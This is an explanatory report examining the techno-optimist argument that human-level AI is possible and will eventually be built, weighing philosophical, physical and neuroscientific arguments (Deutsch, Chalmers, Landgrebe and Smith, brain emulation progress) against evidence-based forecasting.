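# The techno-optimist argument for human-level AI, and how it differs from evidence-based forecasting

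## What is the techno-optimist argument about human-level AI?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine, or a set of machines, that can do the intellectual work of humans about as well as they can. Researchers have pursued it since the middle of the twentieth century, often under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several companies now state it as their goal. Experts disagree widely about when it will arrive, as reflected in the title of IEEE Spectrum's collection of interviews with technologists, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*.

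Many people are confident that human-level AI will arrive. Some of them point to AI systems that keep getting better. Others make the techno-optimist argument, which is that the brain is a physical thing that thinks, and people tend to build what physics allows. They would be just as confident if AI systems hadn't improved for decades.

### The argument and its missing date

In steps, it runs:

1. A physical system, the human brain, produces human intelligence.
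2. A machine could do what that system does (the possibility claim).
3. People will eventually build what can be built, if they keep working on it (the completion claim).
4. So, if the work continues, people will eventually build human-level AI.

Step 1 supports step 2 but doesn't prove it. Someone could accept that the brain is physical and still think that only living tissue can do what the brain does. Step 3 is a claim about people and institutions, so no fact about brains can establish it.

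A fuller version of the argument is *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It sets a higher bar than human-level AI, considering a set of systems that match humans at virtually all tasks and far exceed them at some. The argument starts from the fact that brains exist. No single brain can do every job, so AI Impacts uses the whole human population as its existence proof, with each job requiring one person's labour. Unlike the short version, the page also addresses the possibility that something physically possible is still out of reach for anyone who tries to make it. For example, the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago was possible, but people may never manage to reproduce it. AI Impacts thinks minds are different, because the obstacles to reproducing the waterfall (no usable description of the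 target, and tiny errors that grow) do not seem to apply to them.

The rest of the argument is about why people would build such systems. Systems that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and their makers would probably capture a good share of that value, so somebody would build them. AI Impacts calls the step about incentives "relatively uncertain" because legal or social penalties could cancel the reward. It concludes that superhuman AI is very likely "at some point".

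Steps 1 to 3 give no reason to expect human-level AI in 2030 rather than 2530. A claim about when it will arrive (a timing claim) needs support from outside those steps.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will "before long" be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour), and that such an emulation would be AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long, barring disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. He bases his own odds on different evidence. The history of AI suggests to him that software is the bottleneck, and he writes that nobody has come close to finding the right algorithms. He would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he puts the chance of it before 2100 at over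 one-half.

A line of arithmetic separates the three claims:

P(built by year t) = P(possible) × P(ever built, if possible) × P(built by t, if ever built)

Take someone who is 95% sure of the possibility claim and, granting that, 90% sure that people will eventually finish the job. The chance that human-level AI ever arrives is then about 86%. If this person thinks there is one chance in ten that an eventual arrival comes by 2050, the probability for 2050 is under 9%. With nine chances in ten it is 77%. Two people can agree on every step of the argument from principle and still be that far apart about 2050. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

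### Built is not the same as good

"Techno-optimism" usually involves a value judgment. Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* defines it as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. The techno-optimist argument about human-level AI includes no such judgment, so a person who dreads human-level AI can accept every step.

Many AI researchers are close to that position. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave even odds that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, also gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is another example. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*,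 a 2026 post on the blog *Crunch Time for Humanity*, he looks forward with some sarcasm to the day, "a few years from now", when AI starts to build a Dyson swarm, a huge array of solar collectors around the Sun.

### What counts as human-level

Researchers have never agreed on how to measure "human-level" AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, avoided the phrase when they surveyed experts because they found it elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They asked instead about machines that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still objected that they could not say what a typical human is.

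The strictest definition in common use is the one Grace and her co-authors give for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An earlier survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same standard and described it as more demanding than the definition based on most professions.

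Other definitions are narrower, covering only a majority of paid work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, is more specific, requiring machines to collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them in 2019.

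Human-level AI can also be defined by its cognitive abilities rather than its economic effects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weights them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these scores are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of current AI.

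Suppose a company builds a system that scores 100% on this profile but has no robot body and costs more per hour to run than an electrician earns. Hendrycks and his co-authors would count it as AGI, because they deliberately leave out physical skills. It would not meet the standard of "every task better and more cheaply", because it cannot wire a new house, one of the tasks Grace and her co-authors asked about, and a human may be cheaper even at a desk job. Whether it would satisfy OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the world's valuable work is physical.

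Whether existing AI counts as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that existing AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only where the definition measured task performance. It failed on the ability profile and on a definition that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. There was no verdict on the economic definition because evidence that the systems had replaced labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but two definitions that disagree are enough to show that the choice of definition matters.

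The wording of a survey question can change forecasts of human-level AI by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The gap is odd because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers do not know what explains it. They suggest that people may think of physical work only when they picture an occupation, or that some respondents considered what employers would adopt rather than what machines could do. A date for "human-level AI" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines the term.

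### Two kinds of optimism

To find out what someone's confidence rests on, it helps to ask what observation would lower it.

Optimism from principle rests on general facts about physics, brains or technology. Twenty years of failed projects would barely weaken it, because none of its premises implied success in that time. There would be good reason to abandon it if biologists found that thinking depends on a process no artefact could reproduce, or if humanity lost the means or the will to keep developing AI, as in Chalmers's "defeaters". Such evidence is possible but rare, so there is rarely reason to revise this optimism.

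Optimism from progress rests on measured improvement in AI systems, so it should fall if that improvement stops, for instance if new models no longer score higher on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a forecast of this kind in September 2025. He expected that in "another couple of years" it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own (Fortune, 2025). A few years without such discoveries would count against that forecast. The AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and of a famous result about the equations of fluid flow count in its favour.

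Many people hold both kinds at once. AI Impacts bases most of its case for feasibility on brains and physics, but one step cites existing systems that recognise images and write human-like language. It argues that it would be somewhat surprising if doing these things at a human level took completely different methods, but says this only "weakly" supports the conclusion. Without this step, the conclusion would hardly change, so a long stall in AI should leave AI Impacts about as confident as before.

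A belief about what is possible does not fix a belief about how far the work has come:

| | Real progress so far | No real progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible in principle** | AI Impacts, 2022 | David Deutsch, 2012 |
| **Impossible in principle** | Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith | No clear holder |

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, exemplifies optimism from principle. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, he wrote that AGI "must be possible" because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical process. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, which is consistent with AGI being possible. He thought that what defines a person is the ability to create new explanations, and that chatbots and game-playing programs were no closer to this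 than any other software. He thought the missing piece was philosophical and might be a single idea. This doesn't give a date for AGI either, since the idea could come next year or in three hundred years.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is impossible, though they accept that narrow AI, the kind built for particular tasks, works. Fewer people think AGI is impossible than one might expect. J. R. Lucas is one of them. In 1961 he argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, an argument that does not depend on how much progress engineers have made. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose are often listed as thinking human-level AI impossible, but Chalmers points out that their claims are narrower. Dreyfus objected to machines that follow symbolic rules and Penrose to machines that run algorithms, and neither position rules out an artificial system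 of some other kind.

People can change their position as evidence comes in, and Deutsch has agreed to a test that would change his. In 2025, Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch replied that this would convince him, according to The Decoder. In November 2026, a paper claiming a quantum theory of gravity credited GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim read the paper and judged in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that it "doesn't even come close", though he expects that AI will probably get there in time.

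The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet the test either, because a human posed that problem. A colleague made a version of this argument to Häggström within a week of the news, and Häggström saw it as frantically moving the goalposts. That charge is weaker against Deutsch because, a year before the proof appeared, he had already accepted the condition about choosing the problem.

### What makes a prediction a forecast

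A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a set date, so that it can be scored later. For example, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey of 421 respondents conducted around the turn of 2025, asked what the best score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, would be by 31 December 2025. After that date, anyone could compare the answers with the result. One common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gave an event 70% gets 0.09 if it occurs and 0.49 if it does not. A single score may mostly reflect luck, so skill is judged by the average over many questions.

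The techno-optimist argument's conclusion has no date, so it is not a forecast, and a year without human-level AI never refutes it. Chalmers's emulation argument allows centuries and makes an exception for defeaters (obstacles that could prevent the outcome), which is nearly the same as having no date. His separate estimate, a probability of over one-half by 2100, is almost a forecast but lacks an exact number.

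The argument from principle does have evidence behind it. Chalmers supports his premise that the brain is a machine by pointing to biology, where every organ appears to be a complex system of law-governed parts. AI Impacts cites physical measurements, such as that a neuron can fire a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs at roughly two billion cycles a second. Facts like these are better established than any trend in AI scores, but they concern what machines could do and don't show how far engineers have got.

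Forecasters are sometimes less cautious about timing than people who argue that human-level AI is possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed a set of forecasts about 2025 and described the typical respondent, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Chalmers argued for the eventual arrival of superintelligence, but he would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040. Deutsch was surer than most forecasters that AGI is possible, but in 2012 he thought nobody was any better at programming one than Alan Turing would have been in 1950.

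## Is a machine that matches the human mind possible in principle?

Deutsch's certainty about AGI goes back to a physics paper he published in 1985. A simpler argument for the possibility claim needs no theory of computation and treats the brain as an existing example:

1. Human brains do the intellectual work that human-level AI would have to do.
2. They do it through physical processes alone.
3. If one arrangement of matter can do something through physical processes, people could in principle make another arrangement that does it too.
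4. So a machine could do the intellectual work of humans.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise. Dualists who believe that a non-physical mind acts on the brain reject the second. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He sees little evidence for it, but he considers the matter unsettled because people know so little about brains and consciousness. The third premise is hard to deny, but a brain grown in a laboratory would satisfy it, so the argument doesn't show that a computer could match the human mind.

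### Deutsch's universality argument

A universal computer is one that can run any program. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that such a computer could perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". By "perfectly" he meant that, with the right program, every possible result would have the same probability for the computer as for the original, so nobody could tell them apart by experimenting on their inputs and outputs. The computer must also work "by finite means", meaning that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

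Alan Turing's universal machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, does not meet this standard in classical physics. In classical physics, a swinging pendulum can be in a continuous range of states. Each input to a Turing machine is finite, so the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no such list can cover a continuous range. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that quantum theory is compatible with his principle. The quantum machine does some tasks faster than Turing's, but it can compute exactly the same functions on whole numbers.

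On this argument, a brain is a finite physical system, so a universal computer could simulate it. The simulation would respond to any input as the brain would, so it would have the brain's abilities. In the 2012 essay carried by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch relied on a looser claim, that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can emulate an object "in arbitrarily fine detail".

How firmly physics supports the principle is disputed, and Deutsch himself has described it in two ways. In his 2012 essay, quoted in full in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he recalls that universality was a guess until he "proved it using the quantum theory of computation". The 1985 paper more cautiously presents the principle as an empirical one, like the conservation of energy, which physicists would have to give up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. Any proof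 therefore depends on quantum theory correctly describing the system in question. Quanta Magazine reported in 2015 that nobody had derived a modern version of the principle, which requires efficient but only approximate simulation, from the laws of physics. This is partly because physicists can't yet combine quantum theory with gravity, so they have no complete set of laws to derive it from. That gap matters for evaporating black holes, but it would matter for brains only if thinking depended on the same unknown physics.

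Even if the principle is true, it shows only that a suitable program exists. It gives no way to find that program, which might need more memory than anyone could ever build.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers's argument goes further, because its second premise is that people will gain the capacity to emulate a brain. He gives two reasons. The first, which is close to Deutsch's reasoning, is that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and simulating them closely enough would emulate any machine, including the brain. The second is that biologists understand biological machines better and better, and he sees no limit to their progress.

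The physical reasoning is not enough to establish the premise, because emulating a brain also requires measuring it well enough to know what to put in the program. The premise therefore depends on science's track record, and evidence from neuroscience can strengthen or weaken it.

The third premise, that an emulated brain would be AI, is close to true by definition, because an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour and Chalmers here measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

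Besides emulation, he lists three possible routes to AI: writing the program directly, machine learning, and artificial evolution, in which developers vary and select a population of programs. He doubts that direct programming will succeed but doesn't rule out the other routes. Human-level AI could therefore still be possible even if emulation turned out to be hopeless.

### What neural networks can represent

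Neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, have their own possibility theorem. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. It concerns networks of a very simple form:

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here x is the input, σ is a fixed curve applied to each number inside the network, and A, b and C are adjustable numbers. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any positive error ε, there is a network of this form whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the range.

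The reason is easiest to see when σ is S-shaped. Each unit of the network then produces a smooth step at a chosen place. Subtracting one step from another leaves a bump, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights, added together, will approximate any continuous curve.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the theorem seems to imply that some network could produce it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but point out three things the theorem leaves out. For example, the theorem guarantees that some network can reproduce a city's temperature at every moment from January to June to within a tenth of a degree. But it provides no way to find that network's numbers from a few hundred thermometer readings, and no reason to trust the network in July. If the pattern changes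 from year to year, there is also no single curve for the network to match.

### Gödel's theorem

Lucas's argument against machine minds starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. He constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false. So a system that proves no falsehoods can't prove G, which means G is true.

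Lucas reasoned that any computer's proofs come from some formal system, and that a human mathematician can see that this system's Gödel sentence, G, is true, although the computer can't prove it. He concluded that no computer is the equal of a human mind.

The usual reply is that the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Without knowing that, anyone can prove only that "if this system is consistent, then G is true", which the system can prove too. Nobody could be sure of the consistency of a system complicated enough to capture everything a human mathematician believes, and real people contradict themselves. Lucas also has blind spots of the same kind. He can't assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself. Other people can see that it is true, but this doesn't make him less intelligent than they are. A machine also doesn't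 have to be able to prove every true statement to match human mathematicians, who leave plenty unproved themselves.

Penrose accepts an argument like Lucas's and concludes that human understanding relies on a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce. He suspects that a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't yet have, would describe this process. If he is right, Deutsch's principle is false, because Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. Deutsch accepted in 1985 that such a process was logically possible and that a theory of it could be tested. The main scientific objection to Penrose's proposal is that delicate quantum states in the brain probably decay too fast to affect when a neuron fires. Chalmers argues that even if Penrose is right, an artificial device might use the same process.

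### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols in the rulebook and passes out answers that a native speaker would find good, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer, like the person in the room, only follows rules for handling symbols.

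Some philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even though the person does not. Chalmers similarly argues that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs would also have the important inner aspects of a mind.

The claim that human-level AI is possible doesn't depend on either reply. Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker and questions only whether it understands. This report defines human-level AI as a machine that can do the work. If Searle is right, such a machine might understand nothing, which would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it but wouldn't make it less able.

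Searle had another argument that does concern whether such a machine is possible. He thought that describing the mind as a computer program was just one more metaphor, like earlier comparisons to steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch answered that it isn't a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from known physics. Nobody ever had a similar reason to think that a steam engine could do whatever a brain does.

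### Embodiment

Brains evolved to control bodies, and some researchers think that intelligence can't be separated from that job. Tuthill and three co-authors at the University of Washington write in *The digital sphinx* (2026) that animal intelligence "emerges from dynamic interactions between the nervous system and the body". On this view, a brain simulation without a body would leave out much of what makes an animal intelligent.

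Most people who hold this view, including Tuthill's team, conclude that a simulated brain needs a body, and build virtual ones. Deutsch's principle covers bodies as well as brains, since both are physical systems, so needing a body makes the task larger but not impossible. How much larger depends on the definition of human-level AI, since proving theorems takes less contact with the physical world than wiring a house.

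Landgrebe and Smith defend a stronger version. They argue that people use practical intelligence without being conscious of it, so nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. But people pass on few of their practical skills as data. A child learns to walk by trying and falling, and a robot can also learn from the results of its own movements. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that machines cannot learn practical skills well enough this way.

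### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

The most developed recent case against the possibility claim is Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose second edition appeared in 2025. Their October 2026 paper restates the argument and answers critics. They are materialists, so they don't claim that anything non-physical happens in the brain, and they don't think the problem is a shortage of computing power. In outline, they argue:

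1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system has parts that affect one another and energy constantly flowing through it. Its behaviour depends on context, and it evolves, so even its range of possible states changes.

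Their formal argument is about ergodicity. Take a system that changes by a fixed rule which preserves probabilities. It is ergodic if every set of states that the rule maps onto itself has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the system has no separate regions in which it could get stuck. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what follows for any quantity f that one might measure:

(1/n) × [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] → E[f] as n grows

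The left side is the average over time in one run of the system, and E[f] is the average over all its possible states. In an ergodic system, a long enough run therefore gives the overall average. Flipping a fair coin is ergodic because one person who flips it forever gets heads half the time, which is also the average across many people flipping once. The process is non-ergodic if each person instead draws a coin at random from a bag containing one two-headed and one two-tailed coin, then flips it forever. The average across many people is still half heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails.

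Landgrebe and Smith borrow a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often has, over two rounds, multiplied their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. Someone who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150 and the typical player has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average.

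The link to AI is through the way developers train models. Training makes a model's average error on a set of examples as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × the sum of the errors on examples 1 to n

Statistical theory guarantees that a low error on the examples will carry over to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the examples never adequately represent what comes next. If they are right, good results in training and testing don't guarantee good performance later.

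The gamble itself is a counterexample to part of this reasoning. It is non-ergodic, but its rules never change, so someone who watched a few hundred rounds could estimate the two multipliers and their odds. They would then understand later rounds as well as the first, including the fact that most players lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. But the obstacle to learning would then have to be rules that keep changing, rather than non-ergodicity alone, and how much the rules change varies from one activity to another. Learning can also succeed without a guarantee. A doctor who moves to a new hospital, for example, sees patients from a different distribution and usually copes.

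Landgrebe and Smith agree that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. So at least one physical system handles a changing world, although nobody has ever had a mathematical model of it.

### Their reply to Deutsch

Landgrebe and Smith dispute the universality argument. They call Deutsch's principle a conjecture that modern physics doesn't support, because physics has only incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings.

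Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even if a system can be simulated, people may not have the equations or the starting state needed to do it. Simulating a brain from quantum theory would require its Hamiltonian (the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes) and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as everything in the surroundings that exchanges energy or information with them. Nobody has such a model or could measure such a state. This is a good objection to the premise that people will one day be able to emulate a brain, but it doesn't refute Deutsch's conclusion, because he claimed only that the program exists. Landgrebe and Smith confirm this when they write that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics "uncomputable once known".

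The particle count also overstates what emulation requires. Predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday might require knowing their exact physical state, but building a machine that converses as well as people do would not. Similarly, a chess program can play at grandmaster level without reproducing the moves a particular grandmaster would make.

Their remaining point is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment. That is true, but people can't predict one either, and a machine that handled surprises as well as they do would already be at human level.

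### How far brain emulation has got

Whether people can obtain the missing equations and measurements is partly an empirical question that neuroscientists have worked on for decades. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably produce a made-up one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

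To emulate a brain, researchers need to map its wiring (the connectome), record its activity and build a working model from both. In 2025 they had got this far:

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, 300 neurons | About half |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
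| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, 1% of the brain |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny regions, in clinical settings |

The worm is the best test, because biologists published its wiring in 1986. Four decades later, no one has faithfully emulated its 300 neurons. The best models reproduce its zigzag crawling and some basic responses to its surroundings. Others predict its neural activity for about 20 seconds. Experimenters have activated individual neurons and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their connections. A wiring diagram therefore lacks much of what an emulation needs, which supports Landgrebe and Smith's point about missing parameters.

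Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a virtual body. The model can't learn or form memories because it has no mechanism for changing its connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and others. Enthusiasts soon used the map to play the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

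These demonstrations look more impressive than they are. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the ones whose code was available and found that most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The model that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained heavily on a single track and made little use of its visual input. Others added so much trainable software that the fly's wiring hardly mattered. A more serious whole-brain model, published in 2024, gave every neuron identical properties and scaled all the connections by one number, which its makers found by trial and error. It still reproduced some simple behaviours, so the fly's wiring carries information about what flies do.

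Mapping the human brain is far beyond what has been done so far. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. The images alone would fill at least two billion terabytes. Recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain may run into physical limits, so researchers hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about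 whether it is feasible or useful.

All of this makes emulating a human brain an unlikely way for human-level AI to arrive soon. Emulation may still be possible, since costs are falling and no known law of physics forbids it.

### Does a machine have to model a brain?

If matching human abilities requires a model of the brain, the slow progress on worms counts against human-level AI of any kind. Landgrebe and Smith think it does, arguing that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working. They cite psychiatric and neurological illness, in which a partial fault can do great damage. But these illnesses show only that human brains depend on their parts. A plane with a damaged wing also crashes, but that doesn't mean everything that flies needs wings like a plane's.

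Tuthill's team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" and offer it as a warning against taking lifelike behaviour as proof of a faithful emulation. The result is still encouraging for the claim that a machine could match the human mind, because training produced the behaviour without a correct model of the animal that normally produces it. But walking is far simpler than reasoning, so the result shows only that this is possible for one skill.

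Developers of language models work in much the same way. They choose a network and a training method instead of writing equations for the brain, and training then sets the network's numbers. Evolution also produced the brain without a model of it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models of human language, good enough to produce mostly correct grammar. They therefore disagree with the optimists about how much partial models can do, which people can test.

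Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that evaluations built from constantly renewed material, held back from training and hard to game, will show that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Taken literally, this prediction has already failed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so ordinary conversations routinely produce sequences that no training set contains, and language models answer them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves report that models achieve "measurable, if more modest" results on tests designed to keep the answers out of training.

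A more charitable reading is that machines will fail when a situation is new in kind, such as when a job's goals and rules change while someone is doing it. That claim is still unsettled, and testing it would require a definition of "new in kind", a passing score, and a human score for comparison. Without these, Landgrebe and Smith could attribute any success to familiar material, while their critics could blame any failure on a model that will be replaced next year.

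## If human-level AI is possible, will it eventually be built?

Even if a machine could match human abilities, the techno-optimist argument still depends on the completion claim, which is that people will eventually build what can be built if they keep working on it. The two best-known versions of this claim come from Deutsch and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and only Bostrom's is a prediction.

### Deutsch's principle of achievability

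In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that any transformation of physical objects that no law of nature forbids is "achievable, given the right knowledge". A newsletter post, in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023), quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some transformation broke no law of nature, yet no amount of knowledge would let anyone bring it about.
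2. Its absence would then be a regularity in nature, which people could test.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. That explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
5. So a law of nature would forbid the transformation after all.

Deutsch argues that people with the right knowledge can make any transformation that no law of nature forbids, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope. If no law forbids turning raw materials into a machine that does human intellectual work, someone with the right knowledge could do that too. Landgrebe and Smith think that the models such a machine needs "are not and will not become achievable", so to answer Deutsch they must identify a law that rules them out. They think the mathematics of complex systems provides one.

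The principle can seem trivial, as if it meant only that people can do something when they know how. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises this objection and replies that the principle is about barriers. Deutsch denies that anything physics allows would stay out of reach no matter how much people learned. That is a substantial claim, but steps 3 and 4 are open to doubt, because a technology might stay out of reach for many unrelated reasons with no underlying law.

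Even if the principle is true, it doesn't imply that anyone will get the knowledge. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from the same book, Deutsch describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He gives the example of President Kennedy's plan to land people on the Moon. Rational people expected that it could succeed, but Deutsch thinks this "was not a judgment of probability", because success depended on solving problems that nobody yet knew about. He also guesses that every earlier period of optimism soon ended and that ours is the only exception so far, which would mean that sustained effort has been rare.

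His technical work leaves the same gap between "possible" and "will happen". In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposes restating physics in terms of which transformations something can cause. He defines a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. He notes that car parts do occasionally assemble themselves through random molecular motion, but so rarely that they would rust long before it happened. In practice a car appears only where there is something like a factory, and showing that a car is possible doesn't show that anyone will build the factory.

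### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is a prediction that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease".

He reasons that the order in which people do research affects when they gain a capability but not whether they do. If nobody funds some line of work for a century, instruments, materials and theory will still improve for other reasons, until the neglected technology takes only a tiny effort to produce. People might also gain the same capability by an indirect route, which would count because the conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices. If language models turned out to be a dead end for human-level AI, for example, another method could still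 fulfil the conjecture.

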